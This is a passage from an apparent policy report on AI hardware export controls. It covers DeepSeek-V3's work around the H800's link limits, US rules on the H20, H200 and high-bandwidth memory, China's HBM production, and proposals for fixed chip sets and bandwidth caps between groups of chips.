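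During DeepSeek-V3's training, communication took about as long as computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which has the chips exchange data for one small batch while they do arithmetic for another. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle time while the pipeline fills and empties.

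Feeding the pipeline from both ends requires two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for both because it had spread the experts over so many chips. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the two-way arrangement later proved unnecessary, so other developers can benefit from the overlap without the extra copy.

Communication also used some of each chip's computing capacity. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (about 15%), the blocks of cores that do the arithmetic, to move data between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up results and convert number formats. It wrote some of this code in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, to reduce interference with the multiprocessors still doing arithmetic.

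### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

The finished system did 432 teraFLOP/s of useful work per chip, or 43.7% of the H800's 16-bit peak. The Apertus run described earlier reached 31% of an H100's peak. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's relative efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high.

Zhao and colleagues report a training rate of 273 billion tokens per day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* gives 2.788 million chip-hours for pretraining, but that total probably includes the later stages of training.

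DeepSeek didn't train the same model on H100s, so its papers can't show how much the slower NVLink slowed training. Much of the engineering would have been useful on H100s too, because they use the same 400 Gb/s network cards. NVIDIA's standard H100 servers also have one card per chip, although Zhao and colleagues describe the eight cards in each DeepSeek server as compensation for the slower NVLink.

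In DeepSeek's design, the network was a tighter constraint than NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that NVLink was fast enough to serve an average of 3.2 experts on each server without slowing the exchange. The model sent each token to eight experts on four servers, or two per server, so some of a faster NVLink's capacity would have gone unused. The clearest losses from the export limit were the option of using tensor parallelism and the time very capable engineers took to work around the limit.

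A shortage of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than slower links did. Even with those links, it designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but it deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The design used eight separate networks, one for each chip in a server, so it needed only two layers of switches. Zhao and colleagues estimate its cost at about $4,400 per connected chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

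### Why BIS dropped the link limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link limit in October 2023. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cited public comments, recent technological developments and the bureau's analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security, but didn't explain what that analysis had found.

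In the text of the new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the link parameter, but the new criteria do not include link speed.

The new rule covered any datacenter chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, regardless of its link speed, so it included the A800 and H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its performance density was at least 5.92. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of the restricted ones.

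Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes the change as a way to counter workarounds. CSIS concludes that the link limit was "too easy to game". It quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

CSIS also argues that manufacturers could understate link speeds or sell chips with adjustable ones. The rule already covered adjustable chips, at least on paper, through the words "programmable to have". The A800 and H800 used neither method. They complied with the rule, which set no limit on arithmetic speed for chips whose links stayed below 600 GB/s.

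### The H20 and the limits of April 2025

After BIS dropped the link limit, NVIDIA designed the H20 with much lower arithmetic throughput and faster memory. The 2023 rule covered datacenter chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, but the H20's TPP was just under that threshold at 2,368. The rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density was only about 2.9. The December 2024 controls on HBM didn't stop the H20's sale either, because they covered HBM sold separately.

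The H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in pretraining because it does only about 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, 15% of the H100's rate. But generating text for a few users depends on memory bandwidth. With the 30-billion-parameter model used in the earlier examples, the H20 could generate up to 247 tokens per second for one user, compared with 207 on an H100.

This advantage disappears when a provider serves many users at once. On the same model, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 10 users and a total of 2,500 tokens per second, less than a sixth of the H100's maximum. Long conversations make the H20 more competitive, because batching doesn't reduce the time a chip spends reading each user's KV cache. Fast generation also helps with reinforcement learning, where producing many samples quickly is a critical bottleneck, according to Zhao and colleagues.

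In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

The government informed companies by letter and didn't publish the limits as a rule. According to the Financial Times, Intel told Chinese customers that it would need a licence for any AI chip that reached one of these levels:

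- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s of the two combined

Reaching any one of the limits was enough to bring a chip under the controls, so a designer could no longer exempt a chip by slowing only its links. The H20 had almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth. A chip with one HBM3e stack, at about 1,000 GB/s, could stay under the memory limit, but a single HBM4 stack at Rubin's speed, about 2,400 GB/s, would exceed it.

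NVIDIA again designed a product to comply with the limit. Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a GDDR card for Chinese datacenters, had 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, just under the limit of 1,400 GB/s. But the card had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth and no NVLink, so it was much less useful for generating text with large models. The limit thus kept the features BIS was trying to control out of the chip NVIDIA could still sell.

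The restriction on the H20 didn't last. In July 2025, NVIDIA said the US government had assured it that it would be granted licences to sell the chip to China, and in August President Trump said NVIDIA would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a think-tank report from October 2025, says the United States had approved only limited quantities. By then, Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D.

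### The rule of January 2026

In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It let BIS consider export applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6,500 GB/s of "total DRAM bandwidth". Exporters still needed a licence, which BIS could refuse.

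These limits are just above the specifications of two existing products named in the rule. The H200 has a TPP of 15,830 and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, while AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The memory bandwidth limit is more than four times the one reported in April 2025.

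Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of all connections between a chip and its DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, GDDR and LPDDR. BIS counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so replacing HBM with equally fast GDDR wouldn't lower a chip's total. The definition doesn't cover SRAM, so Groq's first-generation inference chip, which has no DRAM of its own, would have a total DRAM bandwidth of zero.

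The definition may have another gap, because traffic to memory that a chip reaches over an interconnect can count as interconnect bandwidth instead of DRAM bandwidth. BIS requires exporters to declare interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it. So a designer could connect extra memory through a fast link and stay below the 6,500 GB/s limit on DRAM bandwidth, although this would probably be slower and less efficient than connecting the memory directly.

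BIS also requires an independent laboratory to check the declared specifications before export. The laboratory must:

- have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there
- be free of control by companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes
- have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee
- confirm that the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity in the package don't exceed the declared values

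The laboratory can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. Testing addresses CSIS's concern about understated speeds, as long as a buyer can't later unlock faster speeds. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing because the case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States.

Another condition could do more to discourage special versions for China. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed half of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. A chip that NVIDIA sold only in China would have no US shipments, so none could be exported under this policy. To qualify for case-by-case review, NVIDIA would have to design a chip that American customers also wanted in large numbers.

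The memory limit mainly matters for chips with low arithmetic performance and high memory bandwidth, such as a faster version of the H20. It wouldn't stop the B30A, the smaller Blackwell chip that NVIDIA was considering for China. According to IFP, the B30A would have one processor die and four HBM stacks, half as many of each as the B300, which implies about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Its TPP would be over 28,000, more than 12 times the H20's, so only the arithmetic limit would exclude it.

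The B30A also shows the weakness of any per-chip limit. Halving a chip's memory bandwidth does little to hold back a buyer who can get twice as many chips for about the same money. NVIDIA was expected to charge about half the price of a B300 for half the performance, and IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than one of B300s with the same total arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

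### Whether a stricter link limit would have worked

The history supports CSIS's view that designers can easily reduce a single specification to comply with a limit. This applies to more than link speed, since NVIDIA also reduced arithmetic performance in the H20 and memory bandwidth in the RTX Pro 6000D. A limit can still succeed if the compliant chip is much less useful, but the 600 GB/s link limit failed because the H800, which complied with it, remained an excellent training chip.

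BIS therefore arguably set the limit too high and then dropped it too early. A limit of about 130 GB/s would have left an H100-class chip with its PCI Express connection and no NVLink. DeepSeek's servers then couldn't have used NVLink to pass tokens between chips. If each of a token's eight experts had needed its own copy over InfiniBand, network traffic could have doubled. Communication already took about as long as computation, so doubled traffic would have left the chips idle about half the time, even if communication and computation overlapped perfectly.

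That estimate assumes DeepSeek would have kept the same model design. It could have chosen fewer experts per token, placed them differently or passed some data through PCI Express. DeepSeek had already trained smaller models without full NVLink on its Fire-Flyer cluster, though less efficiently. A stricter link limit would probably have made large training runs considerably more expensive but not prevented them.

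The arithmetic limit had a larger effect on pretraining. Doubling the time each H800 spent on a run would have been equivalent to removing half the chips, whereas the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput. If BIS could limit only one quantity to slow pretraining, arithmetic throughput was the better choice in 2023.

BIS could have kept a separate limit on link speed that applied regardless of a chip's arithmetic throughput, as the April 2025 limits reportedly did. A 600 GB/s limit would have covered the H20, whose NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, from the day it went on sale. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 with the same 900 GB/s could qualify for case-by-case review.

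Fast links are especially valuable for generating text with large mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second per user. Over the 900 GB/s one-way links in NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200. They haven't tested the higher figure, and real systems would be slower. But the calculation suggests that a limit on link speed could restrict fast text generation even where developers have learned to train with slower links.

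## Export controls on high-bandwidth memory as a part

A control on HBM is harder for NVIDIA to design around than a limit on finished chips, because makers of training accelerators can't easily do without HBM and only three companies produce it in large quantities. The US control on HBM is so far the best support for premise 4, that governments can specify and control the hardware behind large-scale training. It has helped make HBM scarce and expensive in China. But it works by limiting how many accelerators Chinese companies can build, and it does little to separate datacenter hardware from consumer hardware.

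### The December 2024 rule

Until the end of 2024, Chinese chip designers could buy HBM with few restrictions, even though they couldn't buy the best accelerators that contained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on HBM itself. The rule took effect on December 2, but sellers didn't have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density (the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit.

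BIS divides bandwidth by area because, under a limit on bandwidth alone, a supplier could sell smaller, slower stacks and the buyer could fit more of them around each processor at little extra cost. Halving both the bandwidth and the area of a stack leaves its bandwidth density unchanged, so smaller stacks don't avoid the rule. The definition also covers any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

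Two of the three main suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. The rule applies to them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that both companies use American machines to make all their chips. Shipping HBM from South Korea to China therefore requires a US licence, which BIS refuses to Chinese companies by default. The restriction also applies to those companies abroad. In CSIS's example, Huawei can't legally buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

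BIS still treats a memory stack as HBM when it is attached only to a small chip that controls the memory. But if the HBM shares a package with a processor and the package's main function is processing, the density limit no longer applies, and the exporter has to check the limits on finished chips instead. BIS considered those limits sufficient, although they didn't stop NVIDIA from selling China the H20 with its fast HBM.

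### The density of an HBM stack

A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024 data lines that run at up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 GB/s. If the stack measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, its density is

819 / 121 ≈ 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre,

more than three times the limit. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* points out that the exact areas used in such calculations aren't known, but the result for HBM3 doesn't depend on them. An HBM3 stack would need an area of 410 square millimetres, about half that of the H100's processor, to come down to the limit.

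The table applies the same calculation to other generations. The areas are approximate.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack, GB/s | Area, mm² | Density, GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E | 1,000 | 121 | 8.3 |

HBM4 is even further above the limit. Micron advertises more than 2,800 GB/s per stack, which would give a density of about 20 GB/s per square millimetre even if the stack covered 140 square millimetres. Gaming-card memory is currently below 2.

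HBM2 falls between the rule's two density thresholds. The controls begin at 2, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets American and allied suppliers ship memory with a density below 3.3 without applying for a licence each time, if they meet certain conditions. CSIS gives 3.3 as the point where the controls begin, but it describes their practical effect correctly. HBM2, which dates from 2016, can still go to China under supervision, and newer generations can't. Officials told CSIS that they intended this.

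The conditions show how closely a regulator can track HBM:

- The company that designed the finished chip has to buy the memory directly, without a distributor.
- The supplier has to ship it straight to the factory that will package it, and the finished chip can't exceed the limits on accelerators.
- If a company from outside the United States and allied countries runs that factory, it has to send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the stacks inside them.
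- If the count differs by more than 1%, the supplier has to resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days.

### Why HBM looks controllable

SK Hynix had 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. BIS therefore has to influence three large companies, based in the United States and South Korea, that risk serious penalties if they break US law. Controlling gaming cards would mean tracking millions of products through shops and resellers.

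New suppliers can't enter the market quickly, because small manufacturing flaws compound as a stack gets taller. Suppose a stack has 12 dies, and one bad die or connection ruins it. If each layer works 97% of the time, about 69% of stacks are usable (0.97¹²). If each layer works 89% of the time, only about 25% are. Real yields also depend on other factors, and manufacturers can repair some faults, but the example shows how a competent memory maker can still struggle with HBM.

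HBM also has few large buyers, so an order for a million stacks from an unfamiliar company would stand out.

The current shortage helps enforcement too, because suppliers can sell everything they make to other customers. SK Hynix's operating margin was almost 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Such a company loses very little money by refusing Chinese orders. If supply came to exceed demand, Samsung and SK Hynix would have a much stronger reason to seek exemptions.

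### Stockpiles before the rule

Chinese companies bought millions of HBM stacks before the rule applied. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and the internet company Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks during the nine months in which the US government signalled that controls were coming. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in December 2024, between the announcement and the compliance date.

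AI Frontiers estimates that these 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. Reaching that total would require every chip to survive packaging. AI Frontiers assumes elsewhere that 70% of packaged chips work, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 million.

A 910C does roughly 80% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so 1.1 million of them would equal about 900,000 H100s. That is around 6% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. More than half of this potential production came from the month in which BIS let sales continue. The estimate assumes that Huawei could get enough processors to use all the memory.

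The stockpile delayed the effect of the control. In February 2026, more than a year after the rule, Huawei was still relying mainly on stockpiled memory from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK Hynix. AI Frontiers expected Chinese factories to make about 7 million units of HBM during 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, but called the estimate highly uncertain. It describes the units as dies, though its calculation works only if they are complete stacks.

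### Chinese HBM in late 2026

The shortage had become severe by October 2026. Reuters reported in September that four Chinese AI chipmakers (Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX) had raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production. Memory prices had risen worldwide, so the export control can't account for the entire increase. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers have turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more, which is more direct evidence of the control's effect.

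CXMT is China's best-known candidate to replace the imports, but most public information about its HBM comes from anonymous sources. The table separates company statements from anonymously sourced reports and, except for the yields, draws mainly on Tom's Hardware.

| Company | Position in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, HBM3 | Sent samples to Huawei | Mostly anonymous reports |
| CXMT, HBM3E | Sent samples to several Chinese chip designers; 20–30% of output usable | Two unnamed people, via Reuters |
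| CXMT, Shanghai packaging plant | Under construction, due by the end of 2026 | Mostly anonymous reports |
| Huawei | Sells an accelerator card with its own HBM | Huawei's product launch; the maker of the memory is unknown |
| XMC | Building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since 2024; no confirmed production | Reports |

By the end of August, *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) had reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to start by the end of the year. The two accounts may define production differently, since manufacturers often run small batches before a process is ready. CXMT didn't comment, and the prospectus for its share sale in July lists no HBM project.

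CXMT's reported yield is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to start four stacks to get one that works, while SK Hynix has to start about 1.4, so CXMT uses nearly three times as much material and factory time per good stack. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's usable chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

Making HBM this way is expensive for CXMT even if its customers pay more. The company's gross margin on its main business was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so every wafer it moves to HBM could have earned a large profit as ordinary memory. A purely commercial company might wait for better yields, but CXMT has political reasons to continue because China's government wants domestic alternatives to NVIDIA's accelerators.

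The Shanghai packaging plant has a reported capacity of about 30,000 units a month, but it is unclear what a unit is. If it is a finished stack, the plant could supply enough for fewer than 4,000 eight-stack accelerators a month. If it is a wafer, the plant could handle more than a million stacks a month before accounting for defects, far more than CXMT has shown it can make.

Huawei said in 2025 that it would offer two kinds of HBM of its own, and in March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350 card, which uses its Ascend 950PR chip and has 112 GB of HBM. Huawei has no memory factory and hasn't named its supplier, which could be CXMT or another company working with Huawei. When it announced the 950PR, Huawei gave the chip's memory bandwidth as 1,600 GB/s, slightly less than that of the RTX 5090 gaming card. Having its own HBM therefore doesn't yet mean Huawei can match the memory in NVIDIA's accelerators.

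In late November, Tom's Hardware concluded that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. AI Frontiers' forecast of 7 million stacks for 2026 was therefore probably far too high, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is making much more than anyone has reported. Chinese research is further along than production. Huawei and CXMT will present work on advanced memory at a leading chip-design conference in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026), but a successful design can take years to reach good yields.

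### Gaps in the control

According to AI Frontiers, the controls on manufacturing equipment are incomplete. Unless those controls are effective, the restriction on imported HBM will limit China's supply only until Chinese companies can make their own.

The December 2024 rule did cover some important machines. It requires a licence to send China equipment that etches the deep holes for through-silicon vias, if the equipment meets all of these conditions:

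- It removes silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute.
- The depth of the holes varies by no more than 2% across a wafer.
- The holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

BIS chose these numbers to cover machines suited to mass-producing HBM without restricting older processes. But the definition has the same weakness as the 2022 rule on chips, because this part of the rule doesn't apply to a machine that misses even one condition.

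BIS also controls equipment according to the factory that will use it. A month after the HBM rule, it widened its definition of advanced memory because the earlier one, based on a theoretical model, had missed some dies used in HBM (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The new definition includes any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. An American supplier needs a licence to sell almost anything to a Chinese factory that it knows makes such dies. This closes much of the gap left by the machine specifications, but only if the supplier knows what the factory makes. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies to deceive American exporters.

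The rule exempts equipment that Japanese and Dutch companies ship from their home countries if those countries' own export controls match the American ones. South Korea has no such exemption. According to AI Frontiers, Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. Chinese factories can use them to make finer circuits by printing each layer in several passes, although this is slower and causes more defects.

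The rule also omits equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps. This makes a stack thinner and reduces its power use. CXMT doesn't need hybrid bonding for the HBM it is trying to make now, but AI Frontiers expects it to become critical for later generations. BIS could still control the equipment before Chinese manufacturers depend on it.

When BIS issued the HBM rule, it also put 140 companies on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from dealing with them without a licence. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) notes that CXMT wasn't among them. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. It also cites an estimate that CXMT already has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. If that is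 right, controls on new machines will have little effect until then, and CXMT could improve its yields in the meantime.

Another gap is the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that smugglers were abusing this exemption. Legal exports can also undermine the control. An H200 sold to China under the January 2026 policy includes HBM that the buyer couldn't have imported separately, although Huawei can't use that memory in its own chips while it remains in the H200.

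### Whether the control speeds up Chinese production

Restricting HBM may help CXMT by giving it customers it wouldn't otherwise have. A chip designer with access to SK Hynix's memory would have little reason to buy CXMT's HBM3E, which performs like an older generation and, according to one of Reuters' sources, is likely to cost more than foreign equivalents. Chinese designers are testing CXMT's memory because they can't get enough of the alternatives. Their orders would give CXMT revenue and production experience, which would both help it improve yields.

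China was trying to make its own memory long before the export control. CXMT was founded in 2016, entered the market with government funding, and was developing HBM3E internally as early as 2024. It now funds its expansion mainly from the boom in ordinary memory. The Korea Times reports a profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026 and a share sale in July that raised 66.6 billion yuan. CXMT could afford to develop HBM even if Chinese designers were free to import it, so the control probably affects how urgently CXMT develops HBM more than whether it does.

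Laila Khawaja, research director at Gavekal Technologies, told The Korea Times that the remaining technology gap is "hard to close". She also expects the Chinese and foreign memory markets to develop separate supply chains. This separation would make it harder for the United States to influence Chinese production later, even if Chinese products remained inferior.

So far, the control has probably reduced China's production of accelerators on balance. The 7 million stacks that Chinese buyers got from Samsung in one month were enough for about 600,000 working accelerators, while CXMT was still preparing for limited production almost two years later. That comparison overstates the loss somewhat, because the buyers were rushing to stock up and couldn't have bought that many every month. By 2026 they would also have had to compete with NVIDIA for scarce supplies.

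The balance could change after 2027. If CXMT reaches yields near SK Hynix's, the United States will have given up China's dependence on foreign memory suppliers in exchange for a few years of lower Chinese accelerator production. The value of that trade would depend on how much those years mattered for AI development. If equipment controls keep CXMT's yields low, the import restriction will remain useful for much longer.

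### Accelerator production and consumer hardware

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips. An HBM control suits that purpose because a country that can't buy enough accelerators needs the memory to build them. The control can work even if Chinese buyers can still get any gaming card.

The control would do little to keep HBM out of consumer products. If AMD put HBM in a gaming card again, the memory would be packaged with a processor, so the density limit wouldn't apply when AMD exported the card. Whether the card needed a licence would depend on the limits on finished chips. BIS also recognized that some HBM might go into consumer electronics that pose no concern for advanced AI. Its temporary licence for certain manufacturing work in China allows such products to be sold anywhere if they aren't controlled themselves.

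HBM can still help a regulator recognize a datacenter chip. In its January 2025 rule, BIS told contract manufacturers to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a controlled datacenter product unless they could show otherwise. One way to show this was to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the rule raised that limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which gave consumer chips room to improve without falling under the presumption. The limit for chips with HBM stayed at 30 billion.

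Using HBM to identify datacenter AI chips works only as long as consumer chips lack it. The restriction on selling HBM to China loses most of its effect once Chinese factories can make enough good HBM of their own, no matter how far gaming cards and laptops still trail accelerators in memory bandwidth.

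## Limits on how chips are networked

A government can also limit how many chips work together, regardless of each chip's capabilities. Premise 4 is only partly true of such limits. To restrict low-communication training, a regulator would have to cap traffic between groups of chips at a level thousands of times lower than an ordinary training run uses. That cap would still allow text services, but it would also allow much of the computing for reinforcement learning. The US rule of November 2026 instead adds up arithmetic across linked sites, without measuring the links.

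### Chips that run at full speed only in a fixed set

BIS replaced its link-speed criterion in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. It also asked for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers. One answer is the "fixed set", which the American research organization RAND examined in 2024. A chip in a fixed set exchanges data at full speed only with other chips chosen in advance. The government could allow its export under lighter rules, because the buyer couldn't build a large cluster from such chips.

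A manufacturer could build a fixed set as follows:

1. It gives each chip a secret cryptographic key that identifies it.
2. When it assembles a server, it stores in each chip the identities of the other chips in the set.
3. When two chips connect, each uses its key to prove which chip it is.
4. If both are in the same set, the link runs at full speed. All other traffic goes through a slow channel.

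Suppose a set contains eight B200s, which have enough memory to train a 70-billion-parameter model, and its slow channel carries 1 GB/s. With ordinary data parallelism, the set would have to receive 280 GB of gradient traffic for each training step, which would take nearly five minutes. In the earlier 4,096-GPU example, a whole step took 1.4 seconds. The buyer could still serve models or train smaller ones within the set.

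A restriction on networking has to cover every route out of the chip. DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster passed gradients through PCI Express slots and the servers' main memory, so restricting NVLink alone wouldn't have stopped it. But chips also receive prompts, training text and model weights through PCI Express, so slowing it inconveniences legitimate users too.

Covenant-72B shows how slow the channel would have to be, because its participants had fast links only inside their own servers, much as buyers of fixed sets would. Each of the 20 participants downloaded about 37 GB per round of roughly 12 minutes, or about 50 MB/s. Slowing a similar run tenfold would require a limit of about 5 MB/s. At that speed, loading a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take a buyer about two hours.

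Repairs would also be awkward. If one chip failed, the owner couldn't replace it without help from someone authorized to change the set of chips, and whoever held that authority would become a target for theft or bribery.

No manufacturer sells a chip with a tamper-resistant version of this feature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. On-chip metering, which would count a chip's calculations and could stop it at a licensed maximum, is rated "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. A fixed set needs much of the same technology, since the chip has to identify itself and enforce a rule against its owner's wishes.

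Ansari compares three designs for metering, and each could also support a fixed set:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip could each check for a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. They provide redundancy but are physically exposed.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure could inspect everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is the most natural place to enforce a fixed set, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
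- The manufacturer could adapt counters that the H100 already has for NVLink and PCI Express traffic. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to defeat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore not cover most chips in use until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would give governments less leverage over it. He also argues that the hardware only has to reveal tampering to inspectors, as seals do in nuclear safeguards, which is easier than making tampering impossible. That standard works under a treaty with inspections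 but does little for an exporter whose chips have disappeared into a country that admits no inspectors.

### Bandwidth caps between groups of chips

Countries that allowed inspections could limit traffic between chips without special chips. Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have proposed dividing a datacenter into groups of chips and capping the bandwidth between groups, so that a site can serve models but can't train large ones. Inspectors would check the cables and network cards, or install their own meters, without needing to read the traffic.

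The proposal relies on the difference in size between text and gradients. A token of text takes about 4 bytes. A 16-bit gradient takes 2 bytes per parameter, and in ordinary data parallelism each group receives about twice that, or 4 bytes per parameter, at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each group therefore receives about as much data per step as 70 billion tokens of text.

The 4,096 H100s from the earlier example could be divided into 128 groups of 32. A 70-billion-parameter model does about 140 billion calculations per token, so a group running at its full 16-bit speed could read and write at most about 226,000 tokens per second, or 0.9 MB/s of text. In training, the same group would receive 280 GB every 1.4 seconds, or 200,000 MB/s.

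The table shows the cap that would make the run ten times slower, assuming the chips can compute and exchange data at the same time.

| Training method | Traffic into each group, MB/s | Cap for a tenfold slowdown, MB/s | Cap as a multiple of text traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange at every step | 200,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| 100 times less communication | 2,000 | 200 | 220 |
| 500 times less, as with DiLoCo | 400 | 40 | 44 |
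| 500 times less, with 4-bit values | 100 | 10 | 11 |

If training needs 100 times less communication, the cap has to be 100 times lower. Even the cap in the last row allows 11 times the bandwidth that the text needs. However, a developer could respond by exchanging updates still less often and accepting a worse model.

Other services would have less room under a cap. A model that activates only 3 billion parameters per token could in theory produce 21 MB/s of text on the same chips, twice the lowest cap. Chat services often send each token in its own packet, which can add addresses and formatting many times the size of the token. A 1 MB image is as large as 250,000 tokens. Some providers also process a prompt on one set of chips and write the answer on another, so they must move the KV cache between them. At 10 MB/s, moving the 7.1 GB cache that Epoch AI assumes for an 8,000-token conversation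 would take 12 minutes, so a provider would have to keep each conversation inside one group.

The groups also have to be small. Without any outside traffic, a rack of 72 chips with the B200's arithmetic throughput could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about three and a half months at 40% of its peak speed. The same rack would need about 245 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. A cap on traffic between racks could therefore block frontier pretraining but still allow the training of models that developers considered large in 2023. Smaller groups would stop more training, but they might not have enough memory to serve the largest models.

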